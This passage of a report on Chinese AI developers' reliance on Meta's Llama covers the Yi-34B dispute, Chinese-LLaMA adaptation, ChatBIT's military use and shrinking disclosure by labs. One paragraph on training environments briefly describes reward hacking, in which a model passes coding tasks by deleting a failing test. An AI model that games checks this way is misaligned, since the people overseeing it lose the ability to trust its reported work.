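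That answer deals with people who run the finished model, but leaves open which code 01.AI's engineers used to develop it. *Yi* says the code "is based on LLaMA's implementation", which could refer to Meta's own files or to Hugging Face's version. If the engineers adapted files that Meta distributed with Llama 2, JosephusCheung's argument becomes much stronger. The company's remark about fully testing Llama raises a similar doubt, because a court might decide that testing Llama 2 to guide another model's design counts as using it to improve that model.

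The condition about 700 million users hardly mattered to 01.AI. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, Meta counted users in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. That month was June 2023, when 01.AI was only starting work. JosephusCheung mistakenly treated the condition as a limit the company might one day exceed. The condition could have affected a company such as Tencent, whose WeChat app already had more than a billion users, if Yi had been a derivative of Llama 2 and Tencent had wanted to use it.

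JosephusCheung also expected Meta, 01.AI and anyone who modified Yi to become joint owners. But under the license, a licensee, rather than Meta, owns the changes it makes. The license does not settle ownership between 01.AI and its users.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, from July 2024, keeps the condition about 700 million users but no longer bans using Llama to improve other models. JosephusCheung's argument depended on that ban.

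### The New York Times article and EleutherAI's reply

The case reached a much larger audience on 21 February 2024, when the *New York Times* published *China’s Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist* (Mozur, Liu and Metz, 2024), an article on China's reliance on American AI. The article opened with 01.AI, reporting that some of its technology came from Llama and that the start-up "then built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data". Most readers would conclude that 01.AI had taken Meta's trained model and continued training it.

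In an emailed statement that the article also reported, Lee said 01.AI had built its model on Llama "like most other A.I. companies" and had trained it from scratch with its own data and algorithms. "Built on" could refer to Llama's architecture or its weights, but only the first is compatible with training from scratch.

EleutherAI replied that Mozur and colleagues had misread the Hugging Face discussion. Hartford had asked for names to be changed so that existing tools would work, and neither his request nor the shared architecture showed that 01.AI had used Meta's trained model. EleutherAI argued that training data is the main difference between language models, and that Meta had disclosed almost nothing useful about its training data. Meta said only that it had trained Llama 2 on a new mix of publicly available text, without data from its own products, and had tried to remove sites with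 a lot of personal information. A company could not rebuild the training text from that description. EleutherAI did not accuse the reporters of negligence, since the discussion was hard to interpret without a background in the field. It also took no position on the wider competition between the United States and China.

01.AI published its technical report two weeks after the article. The company had trained Yi-34B on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Simple rules removed the most obviously poor text, and four scoring models were then used to filter the remaining pages. One discarded text that a small language model predicted unusually poorly, another gave higher scores to pages similar to Wikipedia, a third identified incoherent documents, and the last removed violence, pornography and political propaganda. The engineers then grouped similar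 pages, labeled the groups by quality, deleted duplicates and reduced the share of advertisements. They wrote that they preferred 3 trillion carefully processed tokens to 10 trillion without extensive filtering.

01.AI treated the architecture as a solved problem, describing it as the standard approach, which other Chinese developers such as Baichuan and Alibaba had also followed. It expected the architecture to perform well if the data were good enough. It chose 34 billion parameters so that the model would fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory; at half a byte per weight, the model needs about 17 gigabytes. Yi-34B also filled the gap Meta had left by holding back its own Llama 2 model of that size.

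01.AI's test results fit its emphasis on data. On CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, 01.AI reported a score of 83.7 for Yi-34B and 53.3 for Llama 2 70B. The gap was smaller on MMLU's English exam questions, 76.3 against 68.9, and the two models scored almost the same in mathematics and programming. 01.AI took these measurements itself, and it never released its training text, so others can't check its account of the data. EleutherAI suspected that bad publicity had led 01.AI to stress how ordinary its architecture was, but that description matches the files 01.AI released publicly.

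### Whether 01.AI could have copied the weights

Developers can also use the files to compare the two models' architectures without relying on 01.AI's word. A model's architecture fixes the dimensions of every block of weights, so a developer can load one model's weights unchanged into another only if those dimensions match.

| | Yi-34B | LLaMA 33B | Code Llama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2023 | February 2023 | August 2023 |
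| Layers | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Numbers per token | 7,168 | 6,656 | 8,192 |
| Attention heads | 56 | 52 | 64 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 52 | 8 |
| Vocabulary (distinct tokens) | 64,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |

Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on computer code. Its 34-billion-parameter model started from the Llama 2 model that Meta had not released, so the table indirectly covers that model too.

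Yi-34B's dimensions differ from those of both Llama models. The matrix that computes the queries in one layer has about 51 million weights in Yi-34B, 44 million in LLaMA 33B and 67 million in Code Llama 34B. So 01.AI did not simply rename one of these models, nor did it load one and continue training it, which is what the *Times* article seemed to describe.

The mismatch does not exclude the possibility that engineers reshaped a trained model and then trained it until it worked well again. 01.AI later did something similar when it made one of its own smaller models deeper and continued its training. LLaMA 33B would have been the easiest starting point for Yi-34B because it has the same number of layers and also uses 128 numbers per head. The engineers would have had to add four heads to every layer, reduce the sets of keys and values to eight and replace the vocabulary with one twice as large.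 None of 01.AI's critics produced evidence of this. It would probably have gained the company little, because Yi-34B was trained on 3.1 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta had used for LLaMA 33B.

The test is less conclusive for Yi-6B, which has 32 layers, 32 heads and 4,096 numbers per token, like Meta's 7-billion-parameter models. It has a different vocabulary and four key-value heads instead of 32, but Google's work on grouped-query attention had already shown that developers can merge key-value heads in a trained model with modest additional computing. The claim that Yi-6B was trained from scratch therefore depends more on 01.AI's own account.

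Comparing the models' weights would be a stronger test. Two models that start from different random numbers should end up with unrelated weights, while a model built from another's weights often keeps traces of them. Anyone can download both Yi and Llama to try this, but the choice of method matters. In a later dispute over another model, the accusers relied on the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely they vary, and TMTPost reported objections that this was not enough to prove copying.

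Neither test would detect distillation. 01.AI could have trained Yi on text generated by Llama 2 or any other model without affecting the shape of the network. Meta's license prohibited this use of Llama 2's output, but the Hugging Face discussion was about names and code, and nobody there showed that 01.AI had used it this way.

01.AI did have time to train the model itself. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By that measure, Yi-34B needed about 15 percent more computation than the largest LLaMA, which took Meta about a million chip-hours. On the 2,048 chips Meta used, the run would have lasted about 24 days, and 01.AI had five months between starting work and releasing the model. Liao (2023), in *Kaifu Lee’s 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*, reported that the company owed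 tens of millions of dollars before its latest funding round, partly because of model training. A debt of that size is consistent with training from scratch but does not prove it, because lengthy continued pretraining would also have been expensive.

### What 01.AI owed to Llama

01.AI most likely took Llama's architecture, adapted existing code for it and trained its own weights. Reusing an architecture this way was normal. Hartford himself told the South China Morning Post that open-source developers often share code and ideas, and that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data.

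01.AI's real failing was not crediting Meta. An AI entrepreneur in Hangzhou, who spoke to the newspaper anonymously, compared proper attribution to citing a research paper. Meta had named the source of each part it borrowed for the first LLaMA. A similar sentence in 01.AI's announcement would have been easy to add, and the two new names would then have been only a minor technical nuisance. Because the company explained itself only after an outsider had noticed the resemblance, its explanation looked like a confession.

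EleutherAI was right about the *Times* article's main error but overcorrected when it wrote that Yi was no more built on Llama 2 than on models such as Google's PaLM. Google never released PaLM's code or weights, so 01.AI could learn from the paper but had nothing to adapt or test. With Llama, 01.AI had working code and, once it had restored the names, many compatible tools. It acknowledged that this had saved effort. Meta also benefited, since every model in Llama's format reinforced that format as the standard.

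Yi-34B therefore shows that a Chinese company relied on an American design and the software around it, but it is poor evidence for the broader claim by Mozur and colleagues that Chinese companies relied "almost entirely on underlying systems from the United States". They had other evidence, including interviews with more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers. Jenny Xiao, an investor in AI companies, told them that models Chinese companies built from scratch "aren't very good" and that many companies fine-tuned Western ones instead. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) also found that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama and its architecture. A company that fine-tunes Llama depends on Meta's data and computing as well as its design, because both went into the weights, whereas 01.AI had to pay for its own data and computing.

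## Building on released weights

A developer who downloads LLaMA's weights, rather than just reading the paper, starts with a model that already writes fluent English. They can extend its vocabulary, continue its pretraining and fine-tune it, or use it to produce training data and evaluate other models.

### From LLaMA to Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca

One of the first Chinese adaptations of LLaMA appeared in April 2023, two months after the original. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) describes each step of building it from Meta's weights.

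LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens included fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. The tokenizer split the rest into three or four bytes, each of which took a token. Cui and colleagues first built a vocabulary of 20,000 Chinese tokens and merged it with LLaMA's, which made 49,953 tokens in total because some were in both. A 28-character sentence that had taken 35 tokens now took 16. On average, the number of tokens fell by about half, so the model wrote Chinese about twice as fast.

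A model stores one table with a row of numbers for each token it can read, and another with a row for each token it can write. Cui and colleagues added rows for the new tokens to both tables and left Meta's rows as they were. The new rows had to be learned from text containing the new tokens, which was one reason to continue pretraining. Cui and colleagues trained the basic models on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text and the "Plus" models on 120 gigabytes, or about 30 billion tokens, which is 3 percent of the trillion tokens Meta had used for its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

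To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a matrix of weights W and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, alongside it:

output = Wx + BAx

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns, the pair has 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. In the 7-billion-parameter Plus model, Cui and colleagues trained 6.22 percent of all weights, nearly all of them in the two enlarged vocabulary tables. A frozen weight takes two bytes of memory, while a weight in training usually takes 16. Training all of a 13-billion-parameter model would therefore take 208 gigabytes, but this method needs about 34, plus memory for intermediate results. Cui and colleagues used at most 48 Nvidia A40 chips, each with 48 gigabytes of memory.

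Finally, they fine-tuned the models on 2 million to 4.3 million examples of instructions and answers and called the results Chinese Alpaca. The examples included 550,000 translations and a set that Stanford researchers had made for their own LLaMA adaptation, Alpaca. Cui and colleagues collected others by automatically querying ChatGPT, so the finished models drew on OpenAI's work as well as Meta's.

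The table shows scores on C-Eval's Chinese exam questions, on which guessing earns 25.

| Version | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA | 26.7 | 28.5 | 32.4 |
| With 20 GB of Chinese text | 27.1 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| With 120 GB of Chinese text | 26.8 | 27.8 | – |
| With 20 GB, then fine-tuned | 30.7 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| With 120 GB, then fine-tuned | 36.4 | 41.5 | – |

Continued pretraining alone hardly changed the scores, and most of the improvement came after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Plus models had more examples as well as more text, so it's unclear from the table which of the two helped. On the same test, ChatGPT scored 54.4 and GPT-4 68.7.

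### How much computing a download saves

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the size of the largest Llama 2, this gives

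6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

Continuing on another 20 billion tokens takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) = 8.4 × 10²¹ operations,

or 1 percent as many. The largest model accounted for a little over half of the 3.3 million chip-hours that Touvron and colleagues reported for the Llama 2 family. One percent of its share is about 17,000 chip-hours, which 64 chips could supply in 11 days.

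The rule counts only the final training run, but a developer who downloads a model also avoids the experiments that preceded that run. Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop the first LLaMA models, or roughly 7.4 million chip-hours. The final run of the largest model took only about one million of those hours.

The developer saves less compute as it adds more text. Continuing training on 200 billion tokens takes 10 percent of the compute used in the original run, and continuing on 2 trillion takes as much as the original run. With that much compute, the developer could train a new model and choose its size, design and data.

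### Why the base model limits the result

*LLaMA Beyond English* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested how much continued pretraining improves a model. It compared three versions of LLaMA 7B: Meta's original, Chinese LLaMA, which was trained on 30 billion more tokens, and another adaptation trained on 100 billion more. All three did about equally well on C-Eval and two other exam collections. Llama 2 7B, with no added Chinese text, beat the 100-billion-token version on C-Eval. Meta had trained it on twice as much text as its predecessor, nearly all of it in English or other European languages, and had cleaned the text more thoroughly. The larger, cleaner dataset apparently helped its Chinese exam scores more than 100 billion tokens of mostly Chinese text helped the older model's.

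The extra text did improve the models' Chinese writing. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 0 to 3. After fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, the original LLaMA scored 1.22 and the 100-billion-token version scored 2.11. After 950,000 examples, the scores were 2.38 and 2.46, so the extra text made little difference once the fine-tuning set was large.

Continued pretraining can also damage a model. Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA on about half a billion tokens of Chinese alone and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between (lower is better). Its perplexity fell from 10.2 to 5.2 in Chinese but rose from 14.7 to 198.8 in English. The 100-billion-token version was also trained on some of LLaMA's English text and code, and its English perplexity was 15.0. A developer who wants to keep what a base model has learned therefore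 needs text like its original training data, which doesn't come with the weights.

Zhao and colleagues also found that extending the vocabulary lowered the quality of answers. After training on the same half-billion tokens and 950,000 examples, a model with Meta's vocabulary scored 2.40 and one with an extended vocabulary scored 2.28. They concluded that extending the vocabulary is a poor choice for anyone training on only tens of billions more tokens of text. But their scores do not measure the gain in speed, which was much of the reason Cui and colleagues extended the vocabulary.

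Reasoning depended heavily on the size of the base model. Cui and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models 200 prompts, had GPT-4 grade the answers and checked the grades by hand. The 7-, 13- and 33-billion-parameter models scored 51.0, 61.5 and 84.5 in numerical reasoning, though the largest had seen only a sixth as much added Chinese text as the other two. Both smaller models answered that a kilogram of cotton is lighter than a kilogram of iron. But the 13-billion-parameter model beat the largest one at writing letters and articles, 86.5 to 79.0. These scores are rough, with about 20 prompts per category. Like the Fudan results, they indicate that added text helped the models write Chinese, while their knowledge and reasoning came mostly from Meta's pretraining.

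Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favors the attempts that succeed, seems to have a similar limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The researchers concluded that the base model's reasoning capacity limited what reinforcement learning could achieve. A model trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 went beyond its base model's capacity. A developer can therefore overcome a base model's limits without a full new training run, but needs outputs from a better model to train on.

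### Producing data and comparing models

Someone who holds a model's weights can have it write or grade training examples without paying for each request or risking a blocked account. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek did this with its own V3 model. To build a system that scores helpfulness, its engineers had V3 compare two answers at a time. They queried it four times about each pair, shuffling the order of the answers, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference. A developer working on its own machines could also train a competing model on Llama 2's output without Meta noticing, though the license bans this.

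Downloading a model also gives developers a better basis for comparison than its published score. The organizers of C-Eval gave one Chinese Alpaca model 30.9, but Cui and colleagues got 36.7 for the same model with their own test program. A developer who has the weights of two models can run both through the same program, so the difference in their scores reflects the models rather than the test.

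Chinese companies also compared their prices with Llama's. DeepSeek's V2 cost one yuan per million tokens at its release in May 2024, about a seventh of the price of Llama 3 70B, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

### How dependent Chinese companies looked in 2024

On 13 March 2024, Premier Li Qiang visited the non-profit Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and saw a slide presentation on the weaknesses of Chinese AI. The South China Morning Post, working from a state television report, quoted the presentation as describing "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because most Chinese language models were built on Llama. More than 200 Chinese models were on the market at the time, but the report didn't include the number that used Llama.

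It is also unclear who wrote the slides. *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) attributed the warning to the academy's researchers, but state television did not name an author, and the slides had the logo of the start-up Zhipu AI. Zhipu told the *Post* that it had built its own model on the scale of 100 billion parameters, so it had an interest in pointing out how much its competitors relied on Meta. The slides described training at that scale on Chinese chips as "very unstable". If that was right, many companies had a practical reason to adapt a finished model.

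In the July interview, the interviewer told Liang that most Chinese companies would "directly copy" Llama's architecture for their applications. Although the remark mentions only architecture, the interviewer may have meant the weights too, because a company in a hurry would more likely have fine-tuned Meta's weights than trained its own. The phrase "built on Llama" in the presentation is ambiguous in the same way.

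If Meta had stopped releasing models in 2024, a company that had borrowed only Llama's architecture, as 01.AI most likely did for Yi-34B, could have kept training its own models. A company that fine-tuned Llama would have had to keep using an aging base model, find another or learn to train its own.

Liang saw a drawback even in borrowing Llama's architecture. He told the interviewer that it made sense for companies that wanted products quickly, but estimated that the design was two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and running cost. He also thought the best Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because of weaker designs and training methods, and that getting less out of their data doubled this again, to four times as much. These were an executive's estimates, and he gave no measurements to support them.

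Weights can provide firmer evidence. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) calculated the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix, tracked this number from a model's first layer to its last, and measured how closely two models' profiles matched. Across more than 110 pairs, models with a common base matched most closely, followed by different sizes from one series, then independently trained models. They also compared the internal patterns of individual matrices. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and 7B were very similar, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was clearly different from both, as one would expect if Alibaba had trained its own weights. A test like this could have shown how many of the Chinese models downloadable in March 2024 were built on Llama in the stronger sense.

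### ChatBIT and the ban on military use

Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters on 1 November 2024 that six researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama to build a model called ChatBIT. The researchers had published a paper on it that June. Two of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the other four were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

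Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted a model that could answer questions about open-source intelligence, meaning information gathered from public sources. In the abstract of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024), they report fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records they collected online. Pomfret and Pang identified the base model as Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. The name in the abstract and the February date both suggest that the base was the first LLaMA, whose weights had been circulating on the internet for more than a year.

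Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other developers had also made from LLaMA. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are weak evidence of accuracy. The Reuters story also mentioned models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) connects that figure with an earlier claim about Vicuna, and nobody had measured ChatBIT against GPT-4.

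Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was unauthorized and broke its rules. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Those trillions are used for pretraining, though, and ChatBIT's dataset was a normal size for fine-tuning, since Stanford's Alpaca had used only 52,000 examples. Pineau was still right to doubt that the records had added much capability, because the Fudan researchers had found that even 100 billion tokens barely raised LLaMA's knowledge.

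In a separate statement, Meta called the role of one outdated American model "irrelevant" given that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American ones. On 4 November it announced it was making Llama available to the US military and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, for purposes that its license excluded. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, thought Meta had probably not arranged so many partnerships in the three days since the Reuters story.

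Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and Meta kept the ban for Llama 3. But Meta licensed Llama 2 worldwide, without excluding China. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the license, after which the user must delete the files, and any dispute goes to a court in California. Meta first has to find out about the violation, however, and a downloaded model runs without contacting Meta. ChatBIT came to light only because its developers published a paper. Meta can't block an account to stop the use, as the developer of a closed model can, and would have to enforce an American judgment against an institute of the Chinese military.

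Cheung called such restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that they are hard to enforce once a model is public. The ban may still deter companies that do business in the United States and could lose a lawsuit there, but it could not stop a military research institute.

Chinese defense researchers also used Llama in projects other than ChatBIT. Cheung describes a study in which researchers at the aircraft manufacturer AVIC had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the moment-to-moment decisions. In a simulation, this setup raised the reward score by 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO used Llama 2 70B in work on the behavior of simulated troops. These papers show that Chinese defense researchers could easily adapt American weights, but not that the military used the results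 in the field. Reuters could not establish whether ChatBIT was in service.

By 2025 the PLA had Chinese models to choose from. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it very likely that the PLA had rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models early that year.

### The move to training from scratch

The leading Chinese laboratories were already training their own models while others adapted Meta's. At Alibaba, Bai and colleagues trained each of the first Qwen models on 2.2 to 3 trillion tokens. Qwen 14B scored 72.1 on C-Eval, compared with 41.5 for the best 13-billion-parameter Chinese Alpaca, though the test setups differed slightly. By the rule of thumb, Alibaba used roughly a hundred times as much computation to train Qwen 14B as Cui and colleagues used for continued pretraining.

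Alibaba later trained its Qwen3 models on far more text than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for Llama 3. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage of more than 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, then about 5 trillion with a larger share of science, code and reasoning, and then hundreds of billions of tokens of longer texts. At that scale, starting from a Llama model would have saved Alibaba little and tied it to Meta's design.

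DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its own V3 base model. The engineers trained a first version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers in the required format. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. If reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities the base model already has, gains like this require a strong base model, which makes owning one more valuable.

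DeepSeek still used Llama's weights in some of its smaller models. It fine-tuned several existing models on about 800,000 examples to make them reason more like R1, and released them in January 2025. Two started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the rest from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. DeepSeek reported that they reasoned better than the original developers' instruction-tuned versions. R1 itself did not depend on the Llama versions, whereas Cui and colleagues had needed Meta's weights to have a capable model at all.

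## What papers, code and weights leave out

Alibaba and DeepSeek could train without Llama's weights because their engineers had themselves worked out what Meta did not publish. Developers who release a model's weights usually withhold the training data, records of failed experiments, the tasks used in reinforcement learning and much of the software that ran the chips. Since 2023 the leading American companies have also published less about their strongest models, so competitors have more to work out on their own.

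### What open releases withhold

Training data is probably the most valuable omission. EleutherAI called the dataset Meta's key competitive advantage with Llama 2.

A data recipe specifies how much text comes from each source, how strict each filter is and the order in which the model receives the text. Suppose a team scores web pages for quality. Keeping the best 20 percent instead of the best 10 percent doubles the amount of text but lowers its average quality, and the team has to train test models to find out which works better. A competitor who knows only that the team filtered its pages must repeat those tests.

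Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Some less prominent developers do publish everything. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

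Meta trained Muse Glimmer, its 30-billion-parameter open model, on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark, using "a similar data mix as the teacher", according to the summary published by IT-Online. That description helps only a reader who knows Muse Spark's mix. Meta also used logit distillation, in which the smaller model learns the probabilities that the larger one gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90 percent and "Lyon" 5 percent, the student learns both numbers, whereas someone who reads the teacher's text sees only one word. Muse Spark's weights were still private, so nobody outside Meta could have repeated this stage in full.

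Failed experiments are harder to notice, because researchers mostly write papers about changes that helped. Many of those changes don't help elsewhere. Türkoğlu cites a 2026 follow-up to the tests by Narang and colleagues, in which Zhao, Lu and others found that most published changes to the transformer still bring no improvement in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A laboratory that has tried twenty ideas and kept three knows which seventeen to skip. Its competitors can see the architecture it kept in the released model, but they can't tell which designs it dropped.

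DeepSeek was unusually open about its failed experiments. Its report on the R1 model describes two methods that failed: using a second model to score each step of the reasoning, and searching through a tree of possible steps as game-playing programs do. Such failures are part of the reason Meta spent far more computing time on developing the first LLaMA models than on the final training run of the largest one.

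Training environments matter more now that developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to work with software tools. An environment is a set of tasks with a program that checks the results. One task might be a software project with a known bug, tools to edit and run the code, and tests that pass once the bug is fixed. If the tests are carelessly written, a model can pass by deleting the one that fails, and training then reinforces cheating. Engineers have to find and close such loopholes across thousands of tasks. The released weights contain the resulting skills, but a company that wants to extend them the same way needs its own environments.

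LLaMA's published figures give a rough measure of how much cluster engineering matters. Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, or about 5.5 × 10²³ for the largest LLaMA model. An A100 chip performs at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training, so 2,048 of them could in theory have done 1.16 × 10²⁴ in the 21-day run. Meta therefore got about 47 percent of the chips' theoretical output. A team that managed 25 percent would have needed about 40 days to train the same model on the same chips.

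Larger clusters also break down more often. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that a run on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If each interruption had stopped the run for half an hour, Meta would have lost about a sixth of its computing time. Its engineers kept the loss below a tenth with software that diagnosed faults and restarted the run quickly. Other developers can learn about the problem from the paper, but they still have to build much of the software to solve it.

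### Forty reports on open-weight models

In a November 2026 study, Türkoğlu found controlled tests for only 19 of 73 claimed novelties and also measured how much developers disclose about training. For the disclosure measure, Türkoğlu found 64 suitable technical reports through the documentation of Hugging Face's Transformers library and drew 40 at random, spread over 2020 to 2026. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every report separately and had to support each answer with a quotation and a page number. A script checked that the quotations were real, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements.

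For another 20 of the 73 claims, the developers offered a comparison in which other things had also changed, and for the remaining 34 they offered no comparison. Twelve reports claimed no new architecture or training method. Of the other 28, 11 included a controlled test of at least one claim, and only four included one for every claim. A single report can noticeably shift these totals, as LongCat-Flash alone accounts for nine claims, none with a controlled test.

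| What the developers reported | Reports (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Number of training tokens | 29 |
| Computation used for training | 12 |
| Data mix in enough detail to rebuild it | 2 |
| All three of the above | 1 |
| More than one training run, or the spread between runs | 4 |
| Competing models all retested under the same conditions | 8 |
| An evaluation by a third party | 8 |

Türkoğlu did not try to reproduce any model, so these figures measure only whether a reader would have the information to try. Only the report on OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, gave all three training details. Its developers listed their data sources, trained on 5.133 trillion tokens and used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for about ten days, or about 61,000 chip-hours. A university with a good budget could attempt that. For the other 39 models, a reader would have to guess at least one of the three training details.

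None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward mentioned a second training run. This is understandable because repeating a large run doubles its cost, but without a repeat, readers can't tell a real improvement from luck. DeepSeek's 2024 report on V3 included controlled tests of two of its three claimed novelties and stated how much computation was used, but its 2026 report on V4 did neither. Türkoğlu found no clear trend in testing across the whole sample.

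No person has yet checked the coding. The two language models' codes for whether a data mix was complete agreed poorly (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the figure of two reports is uncertain. The sample probably makes developers look more open than they are, because it excluded the 80 of the library's 171 language-model architectures that had no linked paper.

### How OpenAI, Google and Meta came to publish less

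These reports all cover models that outsiders can download. Companies now publish much less about closed models. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI listed the number of layers, the width of the network, the number of training tokens and the share of each data source. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all of these, as well as the hardware, the amount of computation and the training method. OpenAI confirmed only that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback.

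OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving technical details out of its GPT-4 report: competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for now, and that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

Google described PaLM in detail in 2022 but withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 in May 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its rules for research papers. According to current and former researchers, the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and staff often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under the new rules. A person close to DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

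Meta released Llama 2, which uses grouped-query attention, two months after Google researchers posted their paper on the technique. A six-month embargo would have delayed the paper until November 2023, the month 01.AI released Yi-34B, which also uses it. Both companies would have had to do without the technique or work it out from Shazeer's 2019 paper on multi-query attention.

Meta remained open for longer. In July 2024 it released the weights of its largest finished model, Llama 3.1 405B, with a long paper that gave the data mix in broad terms: about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages. Meta changed course on 8 April 2026 with Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the model as a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. At first it ran only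 in Meta's own assistant, with a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it more proprietary than competitors' paid models, which any customer could use. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

Meta has since done so, but not with its best models. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day on the danger of leaving advanced AI to a few companies or governments. On 12 October Meta introduced two closed models, which *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, said the company was "still committed to open source", but Meta would not say whether it would release the Wonder models' weights, according to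 Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, three days later. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it was most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had already released version 1.3 and Wonder by then. If Lambert is right, Meta now sells its newest models and gives away an older one. Lambert still calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin, though behind the best Chinese ones.

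Muse Spark Open also comes with restrictions, though it is free to download. A company that earns more than $20 million a month and builds the model into its products needs a separate license. Lambert reads the terms as covering the model's outputs too, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs as training data. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

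### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual assessment of both open and closed developers by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

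In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

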